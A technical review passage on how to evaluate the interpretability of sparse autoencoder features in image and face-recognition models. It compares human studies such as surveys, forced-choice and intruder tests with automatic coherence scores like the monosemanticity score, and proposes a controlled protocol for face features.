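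The images that activate a feature strongly and those that activate it weakly may show variants of one concept or two unrelated concepts. For a beard feature, the top images might show full beards and the weaker ones stubble, so "facial hair" would be a better label than "full beard". If the weaker images showed scarves, the feature would be polysemantic. Grids drawn from several deciles, with one image per person, would help to distinguish these cases. The FaceMINT grid cannot distinguish them for a feature active on 17,000 images, because all 256 images in the grid come from the top decile. Todorov's team go much further down the ranking, with 10,000 images, but they only use CLIP to test whether those images match a phrase chosen in advance.

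### Which images help most in predicting activations

A good explanation of a feature should let someone predict how the feature will respond to new images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *From Activation to Intervention* to compare different kinds of evidence. They studied two collections of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of small image patches from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

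The test used 1,000 random features from each of the eight combinations of collection and model, excluding features that were dead, active too often or active mainly on backgrounds. Each feature had five pairs of unseen images. The two images in a pair were more alike in their original embeddings than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one was at most 15% of its activation on the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received some evidence about the feature and had to pick the image that activated it more, so guessing would score 50%.

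The evidence took several forms. The top images came with a coloured overlay showing where the feature was active, and the text description was one that the same model had written from the top images. Bottom images were those with the lowest activation. For the reconstructions, the researchers raised or lowered the feature in a top image's patch embeddings and used a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Averaging their results over the two models gives these accuracies:

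| Evidence | Birds and cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 60.6% | 72.6% |
| Top images | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 66.1% | 71.9% |
| Top and bottom images | 70.6% | 75.2% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.0% | 75.1% |

Bottom images helped far more than the reconstructions the paper argues for. They added 6 points on birds and cars. Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom images brought another 1.4 points there and no gain on ImageNet. Bottom images also take no extra work to produce once the activations are saved.

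The reconstructions did help with some ambiguous features. One feature's top images showed birds with pale tails, so it could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's pose, or birds in flight. Raising the feature turned the tail white, which suggested colour. However, when the researchers fed reconstructions back through the model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time, so the pictures are an imperfect guide to what the feature represents.

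Bottom images may have helped less on ImageNet because they resemble the top images less. An arbitrary bottom image from a bird collection still shows a bird, whereas one from ImageNet may show a truck. Aligned face photographs are more like the bird collections, so random inactive faces are probably more useful than random inactive images from a general collection. They still wouldn't test many of the explanations that deliberately chosen near-misses can.

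Gu's team also found that a short label loses information. In a side test with 200 bird features, they gave the evaluator either all three kinds of image or a one-sentence description written from them. The evaluator scored 72.9% with the images and 67.1% with the description. The gap was only 0.5 points when they used top images alone, so a single sentence left out more when the evidence was richer.

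The results may not transfer directly to face templates, which have no patches and so no overlay to show where a feature is active. But the prediction test needs only images and activations, and neither face study has tried it. A face version could use two photographs of the same person, one that activates the feature and one that doesn't, so that the evaluator couldn't succeed just by recognising the person.

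## Asking people whether the images share a pattern

Two examiners separately looked at each FaceMINT grid and tried to name what the faces had in common. Rot and colleagues counted a feature as interpretable if most of its top-activating images shared a pattern and both examiners named the same one. All 16 labels in their paper met this standard, including "Infants" and "Nasolabial folds" (the creases that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth).

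A second examiner offers some protection against one person seeing a pattern that isn't there. But both examiners were looking for biometric features, and the procedure also called for an artificial face generated by the software to activate the feature strongly. These shared expectations and hints could lead both examiners to make the same mistake. With 200 features from each of eight autoencoders, they may have gone through 1,600 grids. If only about one grid in 530 misled them both, they would have made three shared mistakes. Rot's team don't report how often the two disagreed, which would show how much the second examiner helped.

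### The survey of 89 people

To check their labels, Rot's team showed people the top-activating images and asked them to describe in their own words what the images had in common. They received 89 responses from people in their research groups and social media circles, nine of whom were experts in biometrics. The team then counted the descriptions that mentioned a concept similar to the label:

| Label | Respondents who agreed | Different people in the top 256 images |
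|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 99% | 132 |
| Infants | 98% | 122 |
| Older men, beards | 98% | 65 |
| Bald white men | 98% | 246 |
| Young male Asians | 96% | 50 |
| Mouth obstructed | 96% | 234 |
| Bindi | 89% | 41 |
| Overweight | 60% | 87 |
| Squinting | 25% | 170 |
| Red cheeks | 19% | 230 |
| Large forehead | 17% | 233 |

For the last three of the eleven labels (27%), at least three-quarters of respondents did not mention what both examiners had seen. With so few labels, the share of two-examiner labels that most people would miss could be between about 10% and 57%.

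The researchers themselves decided which answers matched, so even the high figures need some care. They give "They all look very young" as a typical answer that agreed with "Infants", but it would also fit a feature for ten-year-olds. Someone who wrote only "bald" may have counted as agreeing with "Bald white men", in which case the 98% doesn't show that people saw race as part of the pattern. Rot's team also state that every rate is above random chance, but for free-text answers the chance rate has to be measured, for instance by checking how often the descriptions of one grid match the label of another.

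The survey covered only features that the examiners had already labelled, so it could show which labelled patterns other people don't see, but not which patterns the examiners had missed. It also included no grids without a pattern, so we don't know how often 89 people would agree on a description of a meaningless grid. Five of the 16 labels are missing from the results: "Baseball caps", "Eyeglasses", "Arab headdress", "Dark hair, background" and "Nasolabial folds". The first three would probably have scored well.

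People can also agree on a pattern that isn't what activates the feature. "Older men, beards" scored 98%, but 77 of its 256 images show the same man, so the feature may respond to him rather than to beards. The images for "Red cheeks" and "Large forehead" each show at least 230 different people, but agreement on those two features was very low.

### Wrong label or subtle pattern

"Large forehead" may have scored 17% because the label is wrong, or because it is right but hard to notice. Foreheads vary gradually, and someone who sees only people with large foreheads has nothing to compare them with. The examiners had looked at many other grids, so they had a better sense of the average face. Squinting and red cheeks are also easy to overlook because most people notice age, sex and ethnicity first. A respondent who writes down the first common element that comes to mind may still be able to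 see the others.

The answers that didn't match would help settle this. If 60 of the 74 people who didn't mention foreheads had written "receding hair", the label would need changing, whereas 60 different answers would mean the pattern was either subtle or absent. Rot's team don't publish this breakdown. For squinting, a researcher could also use software that outlines the eyelids to check whether the eyes are narrower in the top-activating images than in random faces.

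Another approach is to give people the label and test whether it helps them pick out new images that activate the feature. If people who have read "large forehead" can do this and people who have read some other label can't, the pattern is real but hard to notice. If the label doesn't help, it is wrong or at least incomplete.

The three labels have little other support. Rot's team tested some labels with edited photographs and others with attribute classifiers, but they report neither test for these three. They did ask respondents who had seen a pattern whether the artificial face showed it too. Only about 20 people had seen each pattern, and of these, 57% said yes for squinting and 67% for red cheeks. There was no artificial face for "large forehead".

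### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers already had a way to test whether people understand a unit without asking them to name anything. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on units from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit most and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Guessing would score 50%.

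Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% of the time with artificial images generated to activate the unit. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 participants, people who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't, which suggests that a face study doesn't need expert judges. With a single top-activating photograph as the example, participants chose correctly 73% of the time. Showing them more examples raised their accuracy, as did showing them the least-activating images.

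Three years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test online with nine models. They picked 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. Every participant answered 40 real questions and five obvious ones as attention checks. With photographs as examples, participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly for all nine models, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was by then almost a decade old.

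Those scores came from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew the new images from slightly less extreme positions, such as the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, scores fell steeply. People had understood little beyond the very top of the ranking. The harder version would need adapting for SAE features. SCOUT's average feature is active on 0.4% of images, so its 99th percentile is zero. The new images would have to come from the lower deciles of the images that activate it.

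The test is also expensive. Zimmermann's team estimated that covering GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, about $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing the 65,536 features of one FaceMINT autoencoder would cost over $230,000. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) put the cost of the nine-model study at $12,000 and replaced the participants with an image similarity measure. Automatic measures still need to be checked against human answers, as a user study did for the monosemanticity score, which rates how alike a feature's top images are.

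### Right answers for the wrong reason

Borowski's team wrote that they were often surprised when participants identified the correct image, and couldn't explain how they did it. Three participants told the team that the least-activating images were important to their decisions. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Julien Colin and colleagues showed how participants can use these images to choose correctly without any idea of what the unit responds to. In one of their examples, the least-activating images show corn. If one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can rule it out and choose the other.

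To measure the effect, they replaced the top-activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These images contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials.

Zimmermann's team had ranked ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32. Colin's team subtracted the new baselines from the original scores, which reversed the order:

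| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above this baseline | 23 | 26 |
| Share of the possible gain above the baseline | 58% | 57% |

The reversal depends on how one corrects the scores. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could gain 46. Dividing each model's gain by its possible gain, as in the last row, makes the two practically equal. The safer conclusion is that a three-point difference between raw scores is uninformative when the baselines differ by six points.

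The shortcut is probably weaker for face features. An ordinary unit can take strongly negative values, and the images at that end may share a subject such as corn. An SAE feature's inactive images all score zero and show a mixture of faces, so they give people less to rule out. But bottom images improved predictions about SAE features in Gu's bird and car tests, so a forced-choice test on faces should still include a version with uninformative examples.

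### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. In the first, people click on the part of a new image where they expect the feature to be active. In the second, they describe the feature in a sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In both tasks, they see nine top-activating images, heat maps showing where the feature is active in each, and an artificial image that strongly activates the feature.

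The study compared six transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had been trained on labelled photographs, while DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were general-purpose foundation models. For each transformer, the team trained a TopK autoencoder on embeddings of image patches, with k = 38 and 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S).

They chose features by their effect on a classifier trained on each model's embeddings. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and, after excluding features active on more than 10% of patches, kept the three that contributed most to the classifier's answer on each photograph. This gave 1,677 click trials per model, covering from 545 distinct features for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. Using the same photographs for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the results apply to influential features, so they can't be used to estimate how much of a dictionary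 is readable.

To score a click, let p be the share of the heat map with lower values than the clicked point, and let m be the same share for the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m if p < m, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Suppose the average value lies at the 70th percentile (m = 0.7). A click at the 85th percentile then scores 0.75, and a click on the point of highest activation scores 1. A click on a point of average activation scores 0.5, which Colin's team treat as chance, but random clicks would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, or 0.40 here. This probably doesn't undermine their comparison, because random clicks score lowest when a feature is active in only a small area, and the models with such features got the highest scores.

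For the written task, the team selected about 300 features per model from across the range of click scores and collected about 900 descriptions per model. They scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops around the most active spots. The baseline for mismatched pairs is 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a text embedding model. These fixed formulas replace the judgement that Rot's team made by hand, but they bring in the biases of the embedding models. CLIP was also one of the six models under test, so the team repeated the plausibility scoring with six other image-text models. ViT-B still ranked first among the five larger models, and SigLIP still ranked last.

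The team recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time. The median scores, with average confidence, were:

| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
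| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on the first three measures. A model's accuracy at classifying or segmenting images did not predict how readable its features were. The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activation was in one part of the image, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. However, six models are very few for a correlation, and FaceMINT's survey doesn't fit the pattern well. Only 19% of people mentioned red cheeks, which occupy a small part of the face, while 98% recognised infants, whose whole faces differ from those of adults.

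Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click and agreement scores and the second-lowest plausibility. Across the six models, confidence had rank correlations of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement, and with so few models neither can be distinguished from zero. Confidence can be informative, since Borowski's participants were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with artificial images. But an examiner's confidence is not enough to accept a label.

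The written task would work for face features without changes. Clicking is harder to adapt because a template has no patches. A researcher could make a heat map by covering random parts of a photograph and recording how the activation changes. The map might help distinguish a feature for foreheads from one for hairlines, but it would reveal little about a feature for age or weight.

### Finding the intruder

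The intruder test takes less work. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised it in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added a sixth that was improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people quickly identify "apple" as the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess.

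Eight online workers judged each set and were paid 7 to 15 cents for every ten sets, so testing one topic cost at most 12 cents. The model that was usually best at predicting unseen documents had the least coherent topics. A similar problem later appeared with autoencoders, where low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee readable features.

After Faruqui and colleagues used the test on sparse word vectors, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, applied it to an early sparse autoencoder. Three workers judged each set of five words, and the majority answer counted. With guessing at 20%, the scores were:

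| Starting vectors | Original coordinates | Faruqui's sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

All three workers gave the same answer on nearly half of the autoencoder's sets, compared with about a fifth of the sets from the original coordinates. The original coordinates, which serve as the baseline, scored only slightly above guessing. A face study needs its own baseline, from the same judges who rate its autoencoder's sets.

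Paulo and Belrose applied the test to language model features. One third of their 56 features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. They did the judging themselves, but the two human labellers' scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87, even though they saw only three to five sets per feature.

For faces, the difficult part is choosing the intruder. If four bald white men appear beside a young Black woman with long hair, anyone can find the intruder without noticing baldness. A white man of similar age with a full head of hair would be a better choice. The intruder should also match the other photographs in sharpness and lighting. Like the choice between two images, this test shows that people can tell active images from inactive ones, but not that they would name the feature correctly.

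### A protocol for face features

The following procedure combines naming and intruder tests with controls that neither face study used. It assumes a trained autoencoder and saved activations.

1. Draw 60 live features at random from across the whole range of densities. Keep one image per person, and set aside half of each feature's active images for steps 4 and 5. List features that are active on too few different people separately, since they may stand for individuals.
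2. Make 60 control grids from random directions in template space, using the images that lie furthest along each direction. Add 20 grids of random faces. The random faces show how often people find a pattern in nothing, and the random directions show how often they name a mere group of lookalikes. Give every grid the same layout, with 16 images beside 16 random faces for comparison, and shuffle all 140.
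3. Ask two people who had no part in training the autoencoder to write a short description of each grid or "no pattern". A third person, who doesn't know which grids are controls, decides which descriptions match according to a rule written in advance. Mix in pairs of descriptions from different grids to measure how often this person accepts a match by accident.
4. Run 24 intruder trials with new participants for each feature and each random direction. Show four active faces and one inactive face that resembles them in everything except the suspected pattern. For a random direction, use four high-scoring faces and one low-scoring face. Draw the four from different deciles in different trials, so that the test covers more than the top of the ranking.
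5. For each feature that received matching descriptions, give other participants only the label and ask which of two new images activates the feature. Give a comparison group the label of a different feature. If the right label doesn't improve their answers, reject it.

A pass mark of 12 out of 24 in step 4 is reasonable. Someone who guesses has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it, so 60 unreadable features would be unlikely to produce even one false pass. A mark of 9 out of 24 meets the usual 5% standard for a single feature but would let through about two of the 60. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, also uses a 50% mark, with between 24 and 54 trials per feature. The features also need to beat the score for the random directions, which may be above the 20% expected from guessing because their top images tend to look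 alike.

These tests take little time or money. At a minute per grid, two people can each name 140 grids in less than two and a half hours. The intruder test needs 2,880 answers, which at ten seconds each takes eight hours and costs about $130 at the $16 an hour that Colin's team paid. Researchers who only want to know what share of the dictionary is readable should test more features with fewer trials each. In a pilot by Colin's team, 30 units gave a steadier average than all 80 units with three trials on a single image.

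Using fewer controls to save money would be a mistake, because the control rate would be less certain. Suppose the two judges give matching descriptions to 18 of the 60 features and 6 of the 60 random directions. The control rate is then 10%, so lookalikes could account for about 6 of the 18 matches. That leaves 12 features, or 20%, as a fair estimate of the readable share. With only 20 control grids and 2 matches, the control rate would still be 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 30%, enough to account for all 18.

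## Scoring coherence automatically

Running the intruder test on all 8,192 features of one SCOUT autoencoder would take people about 550 hours, and a FaceMINT autoencoder would take eight times as long. An automatic score can cover a whole dictionary in minutes. Some scores measure how alike a feature's images are, whatever they show, while others measure how many of the images fit a given phrase. Both kinds depend on how a second model represents the images, so anything that model fails to detect affects the score.

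### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no labels. A second image model acts as judge. In their main experiments, the SAE decomposes CLIP embeddings and DINOv2 is the judge. They compute the score as follows:

1. Embed every image with the judging model and take the cosine similarity s of each pair.
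2. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. Multiply the two rescaled activations in each pair to get the pair's weight.
4. Average the similarities using these weights.

In symbols, with aₙ for the rescaled activation of image n and each pair counted once,

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ.

A pair affects the score only if both of its images activate the feature. There is no need to choose how many top images to include, which is useful because features differ so much in density.

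Suppose four images have activations of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Each pair with image 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 0.98 | | 0.756 |

The score is 0.756 / 0.98 = 0.77. The feature responds mainly to two similar images, and the weakly activating third image lowers the score a little.

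However, the formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the summed weights. With six pairs, that gives 0.756 / 6 = 0.13. The difference is far larger for a rare feature. If a feature is active on 20 of 50,000 images, the printed formula can't give more than about 0.00000015, even if the 20 images are identical. Pach's team report scores of up to 1.00 for sparse features, so they can't have used the printed formula. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's algorithm with the summed weights as the divisor. Anyone comparing scores with the published ones should check the released code first.

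The number of pairs is also a practical problem, since Glint360K's 17 million images form about 140 trillion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi's team avoid comparing them one by one. If hₙ is the judging model's embedding of image n, scaled to length one, and w = Σ aₙhₙ, then

MS = (‖w‖² − Σaₙ²) / ((Σaₙ)² − Σaₙ²).

Expanding ‖w‖² produces every pair's weighted similarity twice, plus the squares that the formula subtracts. The denominator also counts every pair twice. In the example it is 1.9² − 1.65 = 1.96, which is twice 0.98, so the factor of two cancels. The result is exactly the same as before, but the software reads each image only once. For 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

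### Comparing the score with people's judgements

To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one feature or coordinate. They asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 1,000 such questions and 71 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. Participants were paid two cents per answer, about $60 in total.

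The majority chose the grid with the higher score 79.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The appendix gives 100% for that last group, but with either figure, agreement is higher when the scores differ more.

The study deliberately included many pairs with large gaps in score, but features from a single dictionary usually score closer together. In one of the study's autoencoders, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.17, so two randomly chosen features will differ by less than 0.2 more often than not. For gaps that small, people agreed with the score only 56 to 66% of the time. The score can separate the most coherent features from the least coherent ones, but it ranks those in the middle poorly.

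The question was also only about similarity, so a participant could choose a grid of near-identical photographs without being able to say which of their many shared properties activated the feature.

### Coordinates, width and sparsity

SAE features score much higher than the original coordinates. These are the results for CLIP's 768-number embeddings, with BatchTopK autoencoders and about 20 active features per image:

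| Dictionary size | Average score | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 3,072 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The smallest SAE scores far higher than the embedding, even though it has no more features than the embedding has coordinates. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, about 90% of the features score higher than the coordinates. Pach's team conclude that sparsity separates concepts even without extra features.

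But the coordinates were unlikely to score high. Rescaling sets only a coordinate's lowest value to zero, so almost every pair of images gets some weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random images. All 768 coordinates score about 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. A coordinate whose top 100 images all showed parrots would score about the same, because 100 images barely affect an average over the whole dataset. A fairer comparison would set each coordinate to zero except on its highest values, so that it is active on as many images as a typical feature.

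The best score rises with dictionary size, while the average peaks at a moderate size and then falls. The number of features above any given score still grows, because a larger dictionary has many more features. Sparsity has a stronger effect. In a series of Matryoshka autoencoders, reducing k from 50 to 1 raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37, but it also raised the share of variance left unexplained from 25% to 69%. With k = 1, the SAE sorts the images into groups, one per feature, and groups of similar images score well. In a face dataset, many of those groups could be individual people.

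### Why two near-duplicates score almost 1

Suppose a feature is active on only two images in the dataset, consecutive frames of the same video with a similarity of 0.98. Only that pair has any weight, so the score is 0.98 however weakly the second frame activates the feature. The score can't show whether the feature represents a concept or has memorised a scene.

The perfect scores in the largest SAE could come from features that are active on very few images. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the average feature is active on about 1,300 images in the 768-feature SAE but on only 23 in the 49,152-feature one, where many features must be active on even fewer. Scores based on a handful of images vary a lot by chance, which would also explain why the worst scores fall as the best ones rise.

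For faces, the score should use one image per person and leave out features that are active on fewer than, say, 50 people. Repeated photographs of one person can raise the score even when a feature is active on many images. FaceMINT's "Dark hair" feature has 256 top images, and 106 of them show the same person, so that person appears in both images of 17% of the pairs. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.9, the other pairs have a similarity of 0.5, and all the images have equal weight, the repetition raises the score from 0.50 to 0.57.

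### SCOUT's concept agreement

Todorov and colleagues start with a phrase, so they can ask whether the images fit it. After choosing candidate features by selectivity, they collect up to 10,000 images that activate each feature most, with one image per person. Concept agreement is the share of these images to which CLIP gives a score above one half, using the same phrases as in the search:

A = (images that CLIP assigns to the concept) / (all top-activating images).

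SCOUT keeps a feature only if its agreement is at least 80%. With a full set, this means at least 8,000 of the 10,000 people must appear to have the attribute. This is a much harder test than looking at 16 images, and unlike the monosemanticity score, it checks whether a particular label fits.

Agreement of 80% is more impressive for a rare concept than for a common one. If CLIP assigned "bald" to 3% of random faces, 80% would be about 27 times the base rate. If it assigned "smiling" to half of them, 80% would be only 1.6 times the base rate. Todorov's team do not report these base rates, although they could calculate them from the saved CLIP scores.

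A high figure doesn't show the label is specific enough, either. If a feature responds only to elderly bald men, "bald", "elderly" and "man" could all reach 100%. Testing the feature on near-misses, such as young bald men and elderly men with hair, would help choose between these labels.

The fixed set size can also lower the scores of features that detect rare concepts. Suppose only 5,000 people in Glint360K wear a bindi, and a feature responds strongly to all of them and weakly to another 5,000 people. Its agreement can't exceed 50%, even though its strongest activations are all correct. Reporting agreement at several depths, such as the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, would distinguish this feature from one that is wrong at every depth.

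CLIP's mistakes also limit the score. If CLIP recognises 75% of squinting faces and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a perfect squinting feature would score only 75% and SCOUT would discard it. These errors would matter much less if the score were a comparison with random faces, because 75% against 5% is a clear difference.

### A test against annotated images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether such scores can tell a trained SAE from a meaningless one. They used two image collections that people had already labelled. CUB has bird photographs with 312 attributes, such as belly colour, and COCO has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

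For each attribute, they looked for the feature with the highest F1 score, which combines the share of images activating the feature that show the attribute with the share of images showing the attribute that activate the feature. They also tried groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any member was. This suits concepts that an SAE has split into subtypes, such as eyeglasses and sunglasses.

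A match could still come from a correlated attribute, so the team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures with one attribute changed and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. The matched features should switch on when an attribute appears and off when it disappears. For example, if the features switched on in 60% of cases where an attribute was added and off in 50% of cases where one was removed, and never changed in the wrong direction, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

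The team then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching score dropped clearly for both controls, and the edit score fell almost to zero. The average monosemanticity score barely changed on either collection, so a high average alone does not show that an SAE has learned anything.

This result is weaker evidence against using the score on single features, because Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the whole dictionary, which they acknowledge it wasn't designed for. They also describe the score only in words. If they used the formula as printed, every sparse feature would score close to zero, and no dictionary could score much higher than the others. Repeating the comparison with the summed weights would show whether the formula caused the result.

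Klotz's team found that, with CLIP embeddings of birds, features matched the annotated attributes better as the dictionary grew, up to 256 features for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. But the TopK edit score peaked early and then fell sharply, so the larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to real changes. On birds, autoencoders with better matches generally did better in the edit test. On scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Part of the improvement in matching is due to chance, since even an untrained SAE matches more attributes as its dictionary grows, so the team subtracted the untrained SAE's score when comparing sizes.

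All the autoencoders matched the bird attributes less well than simple classifiers trained on the original CLIP embeddings, so the embeddings contained information that no small group of features captured. Features matched to attributes that an edit should have left alone still switched on or off in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. The bird rate is high for features that are each supposed to represent a single attribute, although Klotz's team call these rates low. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits, since a blind recheck rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

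A feature can be coherent and still have the wrong label. The images that most activated the feature best matched to "sports ball" all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. The features matched to orange upperparts responded to birds with orange underparts. A similarity score would probably rate both highly, because the images in each group look alike.

### Do different scores agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the monosemanticity score with a score based on prediction. They trained sparse autoencoders on image-patch embeddings from three models, using three photo collections. A captioning model described patches from the images that activated each feature most. A language model used the captions to infer the feature's concept, then predicted the feature's activations on other images. The prediction score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, averaged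 over up to 200 features per autoencoder.

They compared three types of SAE, each with 12,288 features. The matching pursuit SAE picks its features one at a time, up to 100 per patch. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of model and collection:

| SAE type | Features active per patch | Prediction score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
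| TopK | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.002 to 0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.0004 to 0.015 |

Neither score correlated strongly with the other or with the standard measures, so Chiaburu's team conclude that no single score of this kind is enough to verify that features are interpretable.

That advice is sound, but the monosemanticity scores from Chiaburu's team are weak evidence for it because the team used the printed formula. Dividing by the number of pairs lowers the scores of features that are active on few images. In all nine combinations, sparser SAEs scored lower, whereas Pach's team found that sparsity raised scores. The original DINOv2 coordinates also scored higher than the SAE features, at 0.060 against 0.050, although the features did better on prediction. Dense coordinates give weight to more pairs, so the printed formula would tend to produce this reversal. Chiaburu's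 team call their scores extremely low compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.6 in Pach's paper, but the two sets of scores are on different scales.

The choice of judge makes the comparison even harder. Pach's study used a different judging model for each embedding model, and judging models give different similarity scores to the same two random photographs. The study's CLIP coordinates scored about 0.01 with DINOv2 as judge and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. A score of 0.5 is therefore close to random when the smaller CLIP model is the judge, though it would be excellent with DINOv2.

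Two of the three autoencoders also had unusually many active features. For an embedding of 384 or 768 numbers, the TopK version had about 2,460 and the L1 version had about 6,100. As Gao's team warned, meaningless directions can reconstruct an embedding once enough of them are active, so the low scores are not good evidence about an SAE with 32 active features. The matching pursuit SAE, the only one that resembles the usual designs, had the best prediction scores in six of the nine combinations.

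The prediction score also needs more testing, because its user study covered only two easy features from one SAE, "branches" and "water", and can't show whether the score works for subtle ones. The study started with 21 people and kept the answers of 16. Their scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted the activations better than the average participant, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. In a separate control, shuffling the captions reduced the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions did carry useful information.

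### Using the scores on faces

A coherence score can only reflect similarities that the judging model's embeddings represent. In a 112-by-112 crop, an eye is about 20 pixels wide, and a general image model may represent squinting weakly or not at all. The images for a squinting feature would then score no better than random faces, even if every image showed squinting.

Researchers can test the judge before using it. They could collect 200 photographs of people squinting and 200 of people with open eyes, with the same mix of ages, sexes and head angles. If the judge rates pairs of squinting faces as no more similar than mixed pairs, a low score is not evidence that a squinting feature is incoherent. The same check for hats, beards and glasses would show which of these features the judge can assess.

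Aligned faces also resemble one another much more than ImageNet photographs do, so even random faces may get a high score. The raw score needs a baseline from random groups of faces with the same number of people and distribution of activations. A baseline from random directions in template space would be stricter.

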